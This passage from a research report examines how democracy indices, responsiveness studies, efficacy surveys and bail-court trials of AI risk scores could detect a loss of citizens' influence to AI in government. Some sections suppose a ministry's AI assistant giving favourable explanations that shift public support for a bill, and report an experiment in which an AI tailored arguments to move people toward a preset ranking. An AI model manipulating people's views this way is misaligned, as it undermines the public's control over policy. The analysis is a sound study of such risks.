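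According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project seeks at least five experts to judge each item in each country, and aims for at least three of the five to be nationals or permanent residents. Experts choose each answer from a scale with a written description of each step, then rate their confidence from 1 to 100.

Experts use these scales differently, so a plain average of their answers would be misleading. V-Dem's statistical model assumes each country has a true level, which experts perceive with some error, and each expert has their own thresholds for moving from one answer to the next. Suppose the true level is 1.0, and one expert switches from answer 2 to answer 3 at 0.8 while another switches at 1.2. If neither makes an error, the first will answer 3 and the second will answer 2, even though they see the country identically. The model estimates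 these thresholds and corrects for them. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers seem unreliable.

V-Dem needs different experts to rate the same thing so that it can estimate their thresholds, but most experts know only one country well. It therefore asks them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, and some also rate a second real country. If one expert consistently rates the imaginary countries lower than the other experts do, the model treats her as strict and adjusts her other ratings.

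This procedure works well when experts label the same facts differently, but it cannot make up for facts that none of them know. If a ministry's AI wrote a bill and all five experts believed that civil servants had written it, their answers would agree, and the model would produce a score with little uncertainty.

### The items closest to influence

Range of consultation, one of the most relevant items, measures how wide consultation is "at elite levels" when important policy changes are being considered. Our World in Data's *Elite consultation* (2026) reproduces the question. A country scores 0 if the leader or a very small group decides alone, and 5 if leaders consult elites of nearly every political leaning and from every politically important part of society and business. The item therefore measures whom leaders consult, mostly among people who are already powerful.

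V-Dem's civil society consultation question asks whether policymakers routinely consult major organisations, such as unions and campaign groups, on policies relevant to their members. The three possible answers range from "no" to a "yes" that means important organisations are recognised as stakeholders and given a voice. A government could get the top score by holding careful hearings, even if they didn't change its plans.

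One item out of hundreds does touch on counterfactual impact. Experts rate how far political elites respect counterarguments, from 0 to 5. At 4, elites almost always acknowledge and value opposing arguments, even if they mostly reject them. At 5, they frequently accept such arguments and change their position. Only the step from 4 to 5 distinguishes having a say from feeling heard.

V-Dem identified seven principles of democracy in the literature and tried to measure them. One is the majoritarian principle, under which a majority must be able to implement its will in policy. This is very close to the idea of human influence, applied to a whole country. Coppedge and colleagues write that this principle and one other proved impossible to measure fully "in a coherent and defensible way". V-Dem instead publishes an index of divided party control, which covers only part of the majoritarian principle.

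### Results for 2025

Nord and colleagues classify 44 countries as becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 as becoming more democratic. They estimate that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. The average level of liberal democracy is back to where it was in 1978 when countries are weighted by population, and to where it was in 1995 when they are weighted equally.

Between 2015 and 2025, scores fell in many countries on several of the items that come closest to measuring influence. The range of consultation worsened in 37 countries, the breadth and independence of public debate in 34, the predictable enforcement of the law in 29, and the quality of the reasons leaders give for their policies in 28. The deliberation index, which is built from items like these, fell in 26 countries and rose in 11.

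The project's steering committee describes the same data more calmly, stressing in V-Dem's release statement that most countries are about as democratic in 2025 as they were in 2015. The two accounts are compatible because the declines include some very populous countries. The United States fell the most that year on the Liberal Democracy Index, from 0.75 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score. The committee attributes the fall mainly to weaker constraints on the executive, rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression.

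Researchers can use V-Dem's scores, which go back to 1789 for some countries, as a baseline to check whether consultation was already narrowing before a government adopted AI. The declines in these scores are not themselves evidence about AI, because governments can censor newspapers and ignore legislatures without it, and the declines began long before ministries had language models.

V-Dem's published counts are also better at detecting sharp declines than slow ones. Nord and colleagues count an item as declining only if its score has fallen by at least half a point over ten years, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. An item that fell by 0.04 points a year would lose 0.4 points in a decade and not be counted. These criteria are reasonable because small changes are often noise, but gradual disempowerment could consist of small changes. Researchers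 can look for slow trends in the yearly scores, which are public.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, uses a definition of democracy closer to influence. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) defines democracy as popular control over public decision-making, together with political equality. The indices cover 174 countries with 155 indicators grouped under representation, rights, rule of law and participation. They deliberately include no single overall score, which prevents a rise in one area from hiding a fall in another.

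International IDEA's indicators are less closely tied to influence than its definition of democracy is. Its Rights category, for example, covers access to resources as well as liberties, and its sources include estimates of child mortality, which measure how well people live rather than how much say they have. International IDEA also takes many of its indicators from V-Dem, so if both report that a country is stable, that is much weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

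### Free elections with AI doing the work

Suppose a country keeps free elections, a free press and open courts. Over ten years, its ministries come to rely on AI to draft nearly all bills and to decide benefit, tax and licensing cases. Ministers present the bills, and an elected parliament passes them with few changes. Citizens lose much of their control over the agenda, and few people can explain how a particular case was decided. The table gives the likely effect on V-Dem's items, based on the wording of their questions.

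| Item | What experts rate | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, suffrage, elected officials | How elections run and who holds office | None |
| Range of consultation | Which elites leaders consult | None, if ministers invite the same people |
| Civil society consultation | Whether policymakers routinely consult major organisations | None, for the same reason |
| Engaged society | How wide and independent public debate is | None at first |
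| Reasoned justification | How complete leaders' public reasons are | Could rise |
| Respect for counterarguments | Whether leaders value and accept opposing arguments | Could fall from 5 to 4 |
| Predictable laws | Whether laws are clear, stable and predictably enforced | Could rise or fall |
| Impartial administration | Whether officials follow the law and treat like cases alike | Could rise |
| Access to justice | Whether trials are fair and people can obtain redress | Falls only if experts notice that redress has stopped working |
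| Legislative investigation | Whether parliament would expose wrongdoing by the executive | Could fall if wrongdoing became harder to find |

Possible increases in index scores are the most worrying. A country gets the top mark for reasoned justification when its leaders typically offer complex, nuanced and complete arguments, and a language model can write those for any policy. The country's score could therefore improve even as its leaders understood their own bills less well each year. Scores for casework could rise in the same way, because a system that applied one rule identically to every claimant would treat like cases alike, even if the rule was bad and nobody could get it changed.

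The wording of the impartiality item is also a problem, because it covers "the public officials that handle the cases of ordinary people", and hardly any officials in this country still handle them. Some experts might rate the software and others the remaining staff. V-Dem's model adjusts for how strict or lenient each expert is, but not for experts rating different things.

The formulas show how this affects the headline scores. The Electoral Democracy Index combines five components, covering elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression:

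E = ½ × (product of the five) + ½ × (weighted average of the five)

If each component stands at 0.9, the product is 0.59 and the average is 0.9, so E is 0.75. Nothing in the scenario changes any of the five, so E is still 0.75 after ten years. The Deliberative Democracy Index adds a deliberative component, D:

Score = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × E^1.585 × D

If experts noticed that debate among leaders had become a formality and D fell from 0.9 to 0.6, this score would drop from 0.66 to 0.50. If ministers' improved arguments impressed them and D rose to 0.95, it would rise to 0.69. The same change in government could therefore make a country's score fall a lot, rise a little or stay the same, depending on which index is used and what the experts could see.

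If ministers could not explain their bills, journalists would plausibly report the scandal within ten years, and V-Dem's experts would lower their marks. The experts are less likely to learn of problems in casework, where the evidence lies in millions of individual files. They would also need a question under which to record the problem, and none of the items in the table concerns who or what drafts a bill or how often a minister changes the draft.

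### A pilot index of vulnerability to AI

One small research team has tried to fill part of this gap with an index of how vulnerable countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. It covers 27 countries and groups its indicators under economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. The team argues that it is better to measure vulnerability because existing indices register only damage that has already happened, and damage from AI may be harder to reverse than damage in earlier eras.

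Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark, the least vulnerable, to 28.6 for China. The ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies, partly because 88 of the 117 indicators measure the general health of a democracy and only 29 concern AI. The team included the general indicators so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same level of AI capability. The team may well be right to assume that authoritarian states are more vulnerable, but the ranking is not evidence for that assumption.

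A country's rank also depends on the averaging method. The team takes a simple mean of the five groups, which lets a strong score offset a weak one, and this puts New Zealand tenth. A geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, puts it nineteenth because of its weaker score on polarisation.

The team calls the index an early pilot and acknowledges its limits. The five groups are not a complete list, some data are missing, and the index leaves out ways AI might help democracy. It also treats AI as a tool that political actors use, so it does not cover a gradual loss of influence that nobody intends. It does not yet cover the use of AI inside the executive branch, which the team hopes to add. The country with AI-drafted laws could therefore also score well on this index. A vulnerability score is a forecast about conditions, and nobody can yet check it against outcomes.

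### Whether policy follows opinion

Expert ratings describe the channels through which people might influence a government. Responsiveness studies look at what comes out. If policy changes when the public wants change and stays put when it does not, people may be having an effect, whatever the state of the channels. (Surveys of political efficacy ask only whether people believe they have a say.)

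Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this kind, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a proposed change in policy. They estimated support for each change among people at the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also scored the balance of support and opposition among 43 powerful interest groups. Then they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

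Average citizens' support for a policy, taken alone, predicted its adoption quite well. Gilens and Page then put average citizens, economic elites and interest groups into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. The three together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

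The difficulty is that the two income groups usually agree. Suppose a survey asks about five proposals, and one government adopts whatever most rich people favour while another adopts whatever most average citizens favour.

| Proposal | Support among the rich | Support among average citizens | Government follows the rich | Government follows average citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | Adopts | Adopts |
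| B | 70% | 60% | Adopts | Adopts |
| C | 55% | 45% | Adopts | Rejects |
| D | 35% | 40% | Rejects | Rejects |
| E | 20% | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |

Average citizens fully control one government and have no control over the other, yet the two governments act differently only on proposal C. Someone with records on only A, B, D and E could not tell which country they came from. The committee members who all followed the same briefing posed a similar problem, since they were nearly always on the winning side but their individual votes almost never changed the outcome.

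Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found in the Gilens and Page data that majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they preferred 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

This result could mean that the two groups have nearly equal influence or that neither has any. Suppose a government ignores both groups and adopts a third of all proposals at random. The rich would win a third of the disagreements in which they wanted change and two-thirds of those in which they opposed it. If the two kinds of disagreement were equally common, the rich and the middle would each win half overall.

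Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argues that even where the groups differ in how much they support proposals, they tend to rank them in the same order. In the table, both rank the proposals A, B, C, D, E. If a parliament has time for only two reforms and chooses the most popular, it will adopt A and B whichever group it listens to, and the disagreement over C will not affect the result. Enns concluded that average citizens can be well represented even if politicians attend only to the affluent. This does not help measure influence, however, because it leaves open what would happen if the two rankings differed.

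Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulated data to show that the regression method is prone to underestimating the influence of average citizens. Errors in measuring opinion can distort such a regression. Suppose policy follows average citizens' opinions exactly, the rich have no influence, and the two groups' true opinions have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the survey measures the opinions of the rich perfectly, but random error makes up a fifth of the variance in its figures for average citizens. A regression would then give the rich a coefficient of 0.51 and average citizens 0.43. It would attribute influence to the rich because their accurately measured opinions help predict what average citizens think.

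The error could also run the other way. National surveys reach few rich people, so they may measure rich people's opinions less accurately than those of average citizens, which would hide some of the influence of the rich. Gilens also reported separate evidence in *Affluence and Influence* (2012). When the groups' support for a proposal differed by more than ten percentage points, support among middle-income people had almost no relation to whether it was adopted. The near-zero estimate for average citizens deserves less confidence than its fame suggests, but the replies do not establish that average citizens had much influence either. The question remains open despite 22 years of survey data from one of the most heavily polled countries in the world.

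### Opinion that the institution has shaped

All these studies treat public opinion as something that exists before the government acts. Suppose a ministry wants to pass a bill that 40% of people support. Many citizens ask the ministry's AI assistant what the bill would do, and its favourable explanations raise support to 60% before the ministry passes the bill. A responsiveness study would count this as policy following majority opinion, even if the ministry would have passed the bill at 40% support and the public therefore had no counterfactual impact.

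If this happened across many bills, opinion would match policy more and more closely because both had the same source, and the statistics would look better even as the public's influence declined. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about shifting preferences is a version of this problem, and in randomised trials AI has changed people's political views. The problem is not entirely new. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that American politicians used polls less to choose policies than to find words that would win support for policies they had already chosen. An AI assistant could do this in private, with a different explanation for each citizen.

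Measuring opinion before policy, as Gilens and Page did, does not rule out the institution's influence on that opinion, because an institution can start shaping opinion years before it acts. A better test would use changes in opinion that the institution did not cause. If a flood made people in some regions want stricter building rules, researchers could see whether policy moved there and not elsewhere. Researchers could also survey people before they use an official AI system, or give a random group information from an independent source and compare its opinions with those of a group that did not receive the information. The comparison would show how much of the apparent agreement between public and government came from the system.

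Responsiveness studies would still miss agenda control, because pollsters ask mostly about proposals that politicians or journalists are already discussing. If a ministry's AI left an option out of every draft and nobody else raised it, no survey would ask about it. Surveys also leave out most casework. No national poll has asked what fraud score should delay a benefit advance, for example, so the studies have no polling data to compare with the policy.

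## Surveys of whether people feel they have a say

Since the 1950s, pollsters have asked people whether they have any say in government, but they rarely ask about individual benefit decisions or about options that nobody raised. The answers are cheap to collect and come from the people governments are supposed to serve rather than from experts, though people can overestimate or underestimate their own influence.

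### Internal and external efficacy

Campbell, Gurin and Miller's *The Voter Decides* (1954) described political efficacy as the feeling that political change is possible and that an individual citizen can play a part in it. Researchers now distinguish internal efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to understand politics and take part, from external efficacy, their belief that the political system responds to people like them. AI could push these in opposite directions. A chatbot that explains a planning application might make a resident more confident about objecting. But if the council uses another AI to condense all the objections into a page that no councillor reads, the resident might doubt that it responds to people like them.

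The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 8 Question Design Template* (2023) gives two questions each for external and internal efficacy. For external efficacy, interviewers ask how far the political system lets "people like you" have a say in government, and how much influence over politics it gives them. The five answers run from "not at all" to "a great deal". For internal efficacy, interviewers ask how able people are to take an active role in a political group, and how confident they are in their ability to participate in politics.

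None of these questions mentions a particular agency or decision, so one respondent may have parliament in mind and another the benefit office. The phrase "people like you" is also vague. *People like me*, a paper on group-related efficacy, argues that respondents may take it to mean completely different groups. A woman who claims Universal Credit could answer as a voter, a Londoner or a claimant, and might give a different answer in each case.

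### The OECD Trust Survey

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses one question of each kind in its Trust Survey. The third wave covered 33 member countries and 5 candidates for membership, and most of the fieldwork took place between September and November 2025. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), most respondents answered online, and the survey generally used quota samples rather than random ones. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with digital services than those who don't, which is a drawback when the subject is AI.

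On most questions, respondents choose a number from 0 to 10. The OECD counts 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident. The headline figure therefore falls when someone's answer drops from 6 to 5, but not when it drops from 10 to 6. The main results below come from the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) and are averages across member countries.

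| Belief | Share who hold it |
|---|---|
| Voting in elections has a moderate or significant influence on government | 68% |
| They are able to participate in politics (confident) | 40% |
| Taking part in a public consultation has a moderate or significant influence | 39% |
| Government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a consultation | 32% |
| The political system lets people like them have a say (confident) | 31% |

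On the last question, 52% were not confident. Switzerland was the only country where a majority (65%) felt they had a say, and in the candidate countries the share ranged from 14% to 28%. The Swiss result suggests that answers partly reflect how much say people actually have, since Swiss citizens regularly decide national policy by referendum.

The OECD concludes from the difference between 68% and 31% that voting is no longer enough for citizens to feel heard. But the question on the influence of voting was new in 2025, so no earlier figure shows that voting used to be enough. The questions also differ. The 68% includes 28% who chose only "moderate" influence, and the question was about the influence of voting by "people like you", which respondents could take to mean millions of votes together. A person can consistently believe that elections change governments and that nobody listens to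 her between elections.

The consultation figures mostly reflect the reputation of consultations rather than experience of them, since only 8% of respondents had taken part in one in the previous year. They are still relevant to AI because governments are starting to use it to summarise consultation responses. If two-thirds of people already doubt that officials will adopt what they hear, a survey might not detect the effect of AI summaries leaving out some of the public's input.

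The share of people who feel they have a say has barely changed since 2021. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports 31% in 2021, 31% in 2023 and 32% in 2025 across the 19 countries with data from every wave. The share who are confident in their own ability to participate fell from 42% in 2021 to 40% in 2023 and was still 40% in 2025. An earlier OECD figure for having a say, 37% in 2016, comes from other surveys and a different set of 23 countries, so it is poor evidence of a decline.

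Although ChatGPT appeared between the first two waves, the results don't rule out that AI has reduced people's influence. A national average could easily miss a loss confined to one service. Suppose 5% of adults received an AI-assisted decision this year, and half of those who had felt they had a say no longer did. The national figure would fall from 31% to about 30.2%, a drop smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points even for a random sample of 2,000 people.

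An election can change the national share of people who feel they have a say by more than the total change since 2021. Among people who voted for a governing party, or would have, 38% feel they have a say, compared with 25% of everyone else. If the share of the public supporting a governing party rose by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, the national figure would rise by 1.3 points.

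The OECD treats having a say as an important driver of trust. Of those who feel they have a say, 69% trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they do not. This 47-point gap is larger than the gaps by age, income worries or education. Across countries, the gap ranges from 36 points in Chile to 60 in Australia. In the countries with data from every wave, it widened from 44 points in 2021 to 48 in 2023 and has stayed there. Trust could also lead people to feel they have a say, since someone who trusts a government may assume that it listens.

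In countries that took part in every survey wave, the share of people satisfied with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 67% in 2025, while the sense of having a say stayed about the same.

### Expectations of government AI

In 2025 the OECD asked how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35%), transparency about how and where government uses AI (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). Thirty-seven percent were confident that humans would keep oversight and final authority in critical areas, and 36% were not.

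About a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. The OECD describes the 35% of people who were confident in none of the six outcomes as "very skeptical", but this group includes anyone who answered a neutral 5 or "do not know" every time. According to the OECD's *Survey Methodology*, researchers can request the individual answers, so they could separate the sceptics from the undecided.

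The question was about how agencies "could use AI in the future", so the answers are forecasts, not reports of experience. Many of them probably reflect a general attitude toward government. In the OECD's analysis, the best predictor of optimism was confidence that government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

Even a well-informed person might struggle to answer the item on human oversight. For example, whether humans keep final authority over Universal Credit advances depends on whether the automatic approvals count as critical. The item also concerns officials' authority rather than claimants' influence.

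### Different standards for the same answer

Respondents can also mean different things by "some say". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) compared how much say people in China and Mexico reported having in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say, by 0.67 standard deviations after adjustment for age, sex and education, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not.

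Respondents also rated several invented people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Since everyone rated the same characters, differences in the ratings show differences in standards. Chinese respondents needed much less influence than Mexican respondents before they called it "a little say". After King and colleagues corrected for this, the Chinese respondents had 0.36 standard deviations less say than the Mexican ones. V-Dem uses imaginary countries for the same purpose.

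The same shift could happen within one country over time. If people came to expect less of institutions as AI spread, they might call less influence "some say", and the OECD's 31% would hold steady while actual influence fell. The OECD could check for this by asking respondents in every wave to rate how much say the same few fictional characters have, such as a claimant whose letter an official read and acted on, and another who got only automatic replies. If ratings of the same character rose over the years, respondents' standards would have fallen.

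As with V-Dem's experts, the method cannot correct a false belief. A claimant who wrongly thinks an official read her letter will still overrate her influence.

### Felt and actual influence

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed that people's sense of control can change substantially even when their influence does not. About 1,200 people in Britain read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions in which either humans did the work or AI did it with clear benefits. Reading about beneficial AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points from 4.14. When the description added that the state might become dependent on AI, or that AI decisions were opaque or hard to challenge, the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below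 its level among people who read about humans doing the work.

Felt control changed with what people had just read, even though their actual influence over the British state did not change during the six or seven minutes the survey took. A scandal in the newspapers could therefore lower felt control nationally, and a real loss of influence that nobody reported might leave it unchanged. The experiment also shows why trust is a poor substitute for felt influence. The two are correlated across individuals in the OECD data, but in this experiment reading about beneficial AI increased trust and reduced felt control.

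The effect of the warnings is harder to interpret. Wuttke and colleagues compared a description of AI that spelled out its risks with a description of human officials that left out problems such as lost files or arbitrary refusals. Some of the drop may be a reaction to bad news about government of any kind.

People can also feel that AI has made them more capable without evidence that it has. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews, many of them in people's homes. Users often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives, and they kept using it after serious errors. Fewer reported gains in dealing with institutions. One who did was Koh, a parent in Singapore who used AI to prepare questions for the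 clinicians treating his autistic son and no longer felt "out of control".

The clinic's records would be the place to check whether the son actually received different care. Beacock and colleagues caution that some perceived gains may be illusory. Their sample was small, Google funded the work, and recruiting daily users left out most people who had tried AI and given up. Usage logs give a similar reason for caution, since users tend to give high ratings to conversations in which an AI takes over their judgement.

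In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their personal circumstances and values. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. It made no detectable difference to how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable people found the AI.

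However, participants who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced. A direct question about influence thus detected an effect that a questionnaire about the adviser's quality would have missed. This is encouraging for survey designers, but a difference between group averages does not show that each participant could tell how much the AI had influenced them.

People may misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use AI on four tasks and did so 47% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of 33%. On easy tasks the figures were 38% and 20%. The predictions were based on how people said they would prefer to work, not on their memory of what they had done. Still, the gap is a reason to check officials' accounts of their own AI use against logs.

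The closest comparison of feelings with records in public institutions comes from policing. For Worden and McLean's *Procedural Justice in Police Action* (2017), trained observers coded recordings of 411 police encounters in Schenectady, New York, and the citizens involved also answered a survey. A companion chapter, *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action* (2017), reports that how fairly officers behaved had only a modest effect on how fairly citizens felt treated. Unfair behaviour lowered the ratings more than fair behaviour raised them. The study measured treatment, not whether citizens changed what the officers did, but it suggests that people may not describe an encounter accurately even when asked about it specifically.

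### A survey that could detect a loss

A better survey would use an agency's list of recent decisions to contact the people affected within weeks of each decision. Interviewers would ask about things a claimant can know, such as what information she gave, whether anyone contacted her about it, whether she objected, and whether she thinks any of this changed the result. They should not rely on her to know whether AI was involved, since even the official may not know, as with Universal Credit advances. With her consent, researchers would compare her answers with the agency's file.

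Suppose researchers do this for 1,000 decisions before an agency adopts AI and 1,000 similar decisions afterwards.

| Did the claimant's input change the decision? | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks so, and the file supports her | 150 | 80 |
| She thinks so, but the file does not support her | 150 | 220 |
| She does not think so, but the file shows that it did | 50 | 20 |
| She does not think so, and neither does the file show it | 650 | 680 |

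In both periods, 300 claimants feel that they made a difference, so a survey alone would find no change. But the files show that the number who did make a difference fell from 200 to 100. Comparing the two sources also shows that claimants have not noticed the fall, so they are less likely to complain.

The comparison is only as reliable as the files. A decision that changed after a claimant sent a letter might have changed anyway, and an agency might log a single click as a human review. If AI handles a stage, researchers can rerun the case without the letter and see whether the output differs. For human stages, researchers would need to remove the letter from some files and give them to a second official, because the first cannot forget having read it.

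Other things may change in the year an agency adopts AI, such as the benefit rules or the kinds of people who apply. If the agency introduced the system office by office in random order, researchers could compare offices with and without it in the same month. They would also need to interview people who abandoned their claims, because these people never appear on a list of decisions and may include those with the least influence. The first interviews have to take place before the system arrives, because claimants asked two years later will not reliably remember whether they felt listened to.

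## Experiments on officials who decide with AI advice

A randomised trial can measure how much AI advice changes officials' decisions on average. Records alone cannot show whether an official who agreed with an AI followed its advice or would have made the same decision anyway. In a trial, researchers show officials the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Random assignment means that if decisions in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

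### The AI's impact and the official's impact

People often merge two questions: how far the AI moves the official, and how far the official changes what the AI alone would have done. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a notation that helps to keep them apart. For any case, D(0) is the decision the official would make without the recommendation, D(1) is the decision the official would make with it, and A is the decision the AI recommends. Statisticians call D(0) and D(1) potential outcomes, because only one of them ever happens. The share of decisions that the AI changes is

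AI's impact = Pr[D(1) ≠ D(0)]

and the share in which the official changes the AI's result is

Official's impact = Pr[D(1) ≠ A]

The table applies this to a judge who must either release a defendant or require bail.

| Judge without advice | AI recommends | Judge with advice | Did the AI change the decision? | Did the judge change the AI's result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Release | No | No |
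| Release | Bail | Bail | Yes | No |
| Release | Bail | Release | No | Yes |
| Release | Release | Bail | Yes | Yes |

When both would release the defendant, neither has any impact, since removing either one would not change the result. The case in the last row looks odd but can happen, for example if a printout recommending release also reminds the judge of an old conviction.

The official's impact is easy to observe because the AI's recommendation is on record. It equals the override rate, provided that the institution would simply apply the recommendation if no official were there. The AI's impact is harder to observe, because nobody sees an official decide the same case afresh both with and without advice. A trial can show how much more often officials agree with the AI when they see what it recommends:

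Pr[D(1) = A] − Pr[D(0) = A] = share of decisions moved towards the AI − share moved away

Movements in opposite directions cancel, so the rise in agreement is a minimum estimate of the share of decisions that the AI changed.

### A risk score in a bail court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA gives each arrested person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

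Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record. The published analyses cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper.

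| Share of cases in which | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The PSA recommended bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| The judge required bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| The judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| The judge released someone despite a bail recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| The judge required bail despite a release recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

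Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing it never made the judge depart from a recommendation that the judge would otherwise have matched, it changed 5.6% of all decisions, or about 19% of those on which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. The overall bail rate hardly moved because the changes went both ways, so comparing bail rates alone would miss the effect. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's use of bail from 43% to 52% where it recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where it recommended release.

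The judge's impact was much larger than the AI's minimum impact. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation but departed from it in 24.5% of cases, usually to release someone. If the court had applied the recommendations automatically, 35% of these defendants would have faced bail instead of 26%.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different groups. When the judge had the PSA, the share of women released without bail rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues consider the evidence of a gender difference only suggestive.

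The PSA changed some decisions but did not make them detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or released someone who then committed a new crime. Nobody can observe how the people who faced bail would have behaved if released. But randomisation makes the two groups alike, so each should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge releases fewer of them in one group, more of them must have faced bail in that group. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the number of errors in either, and they found no significant difference.

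The researchers could only put bounds on how the PSA would have performed alone, but those bounds show that it would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. They prefer the judge to the PSA if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was given none of the evidence from police or lawyers, so its result is a poor guide to how a current model would do with the full file.

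### How far the bail result generalises

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on AI in judicial decisions and conclude that AI has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. Comparing a person's answers before and after advice comes close to observing D(0) and D(1) for the same case. But it may understate the AI's effect, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

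The review also gives a misleading figure of 70% for how often judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations. The judge in Dane County agreed with the recommendations in 75.5% of cases with the PSA, and in about 70% of cases where the judge had not seen them. Most of the apparent compliance was therefore independent agreement, and a court that published only its compliance rate would make the PSA seem far more influential than it was.

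The trial had only one judge, who saw the PSA in only half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that showing scores in only some cases could distort the result, because people like to decide consistently and a judge might therefore ignore all the scores. Suppose a judge ignores scores until they appear in more than 60% of cases and then follows every one. A trial that shows scores in half the cases would find no effect, but full adoption would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree, or about 30% of decisions in Dane County. The judge there did respond to the PSA, so this extreme version does not fit, but a milder one could.

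Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less to the AI's advice as they see more high-risk warnings or notice more mistakes. An agency could therefore change how much its officials defer to the same software by lowering the threshold for a warning. Researchers could test for such effects by giving different judges advice on different shares of their cases. If a judge sees advice on only some cases, the judge might also learn from it and apply the same reasoning to the rest. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then be more alike, and the trial would underestimate the AI's impact.

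### A score that workers used without following it

In the bail court, researchers could count how often the judge agreed with a recommendation. But many AI tools provide only a score, and officials may learn from it without doing what it seems to imply. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports evidence of this from a trial in a large Colorado county.

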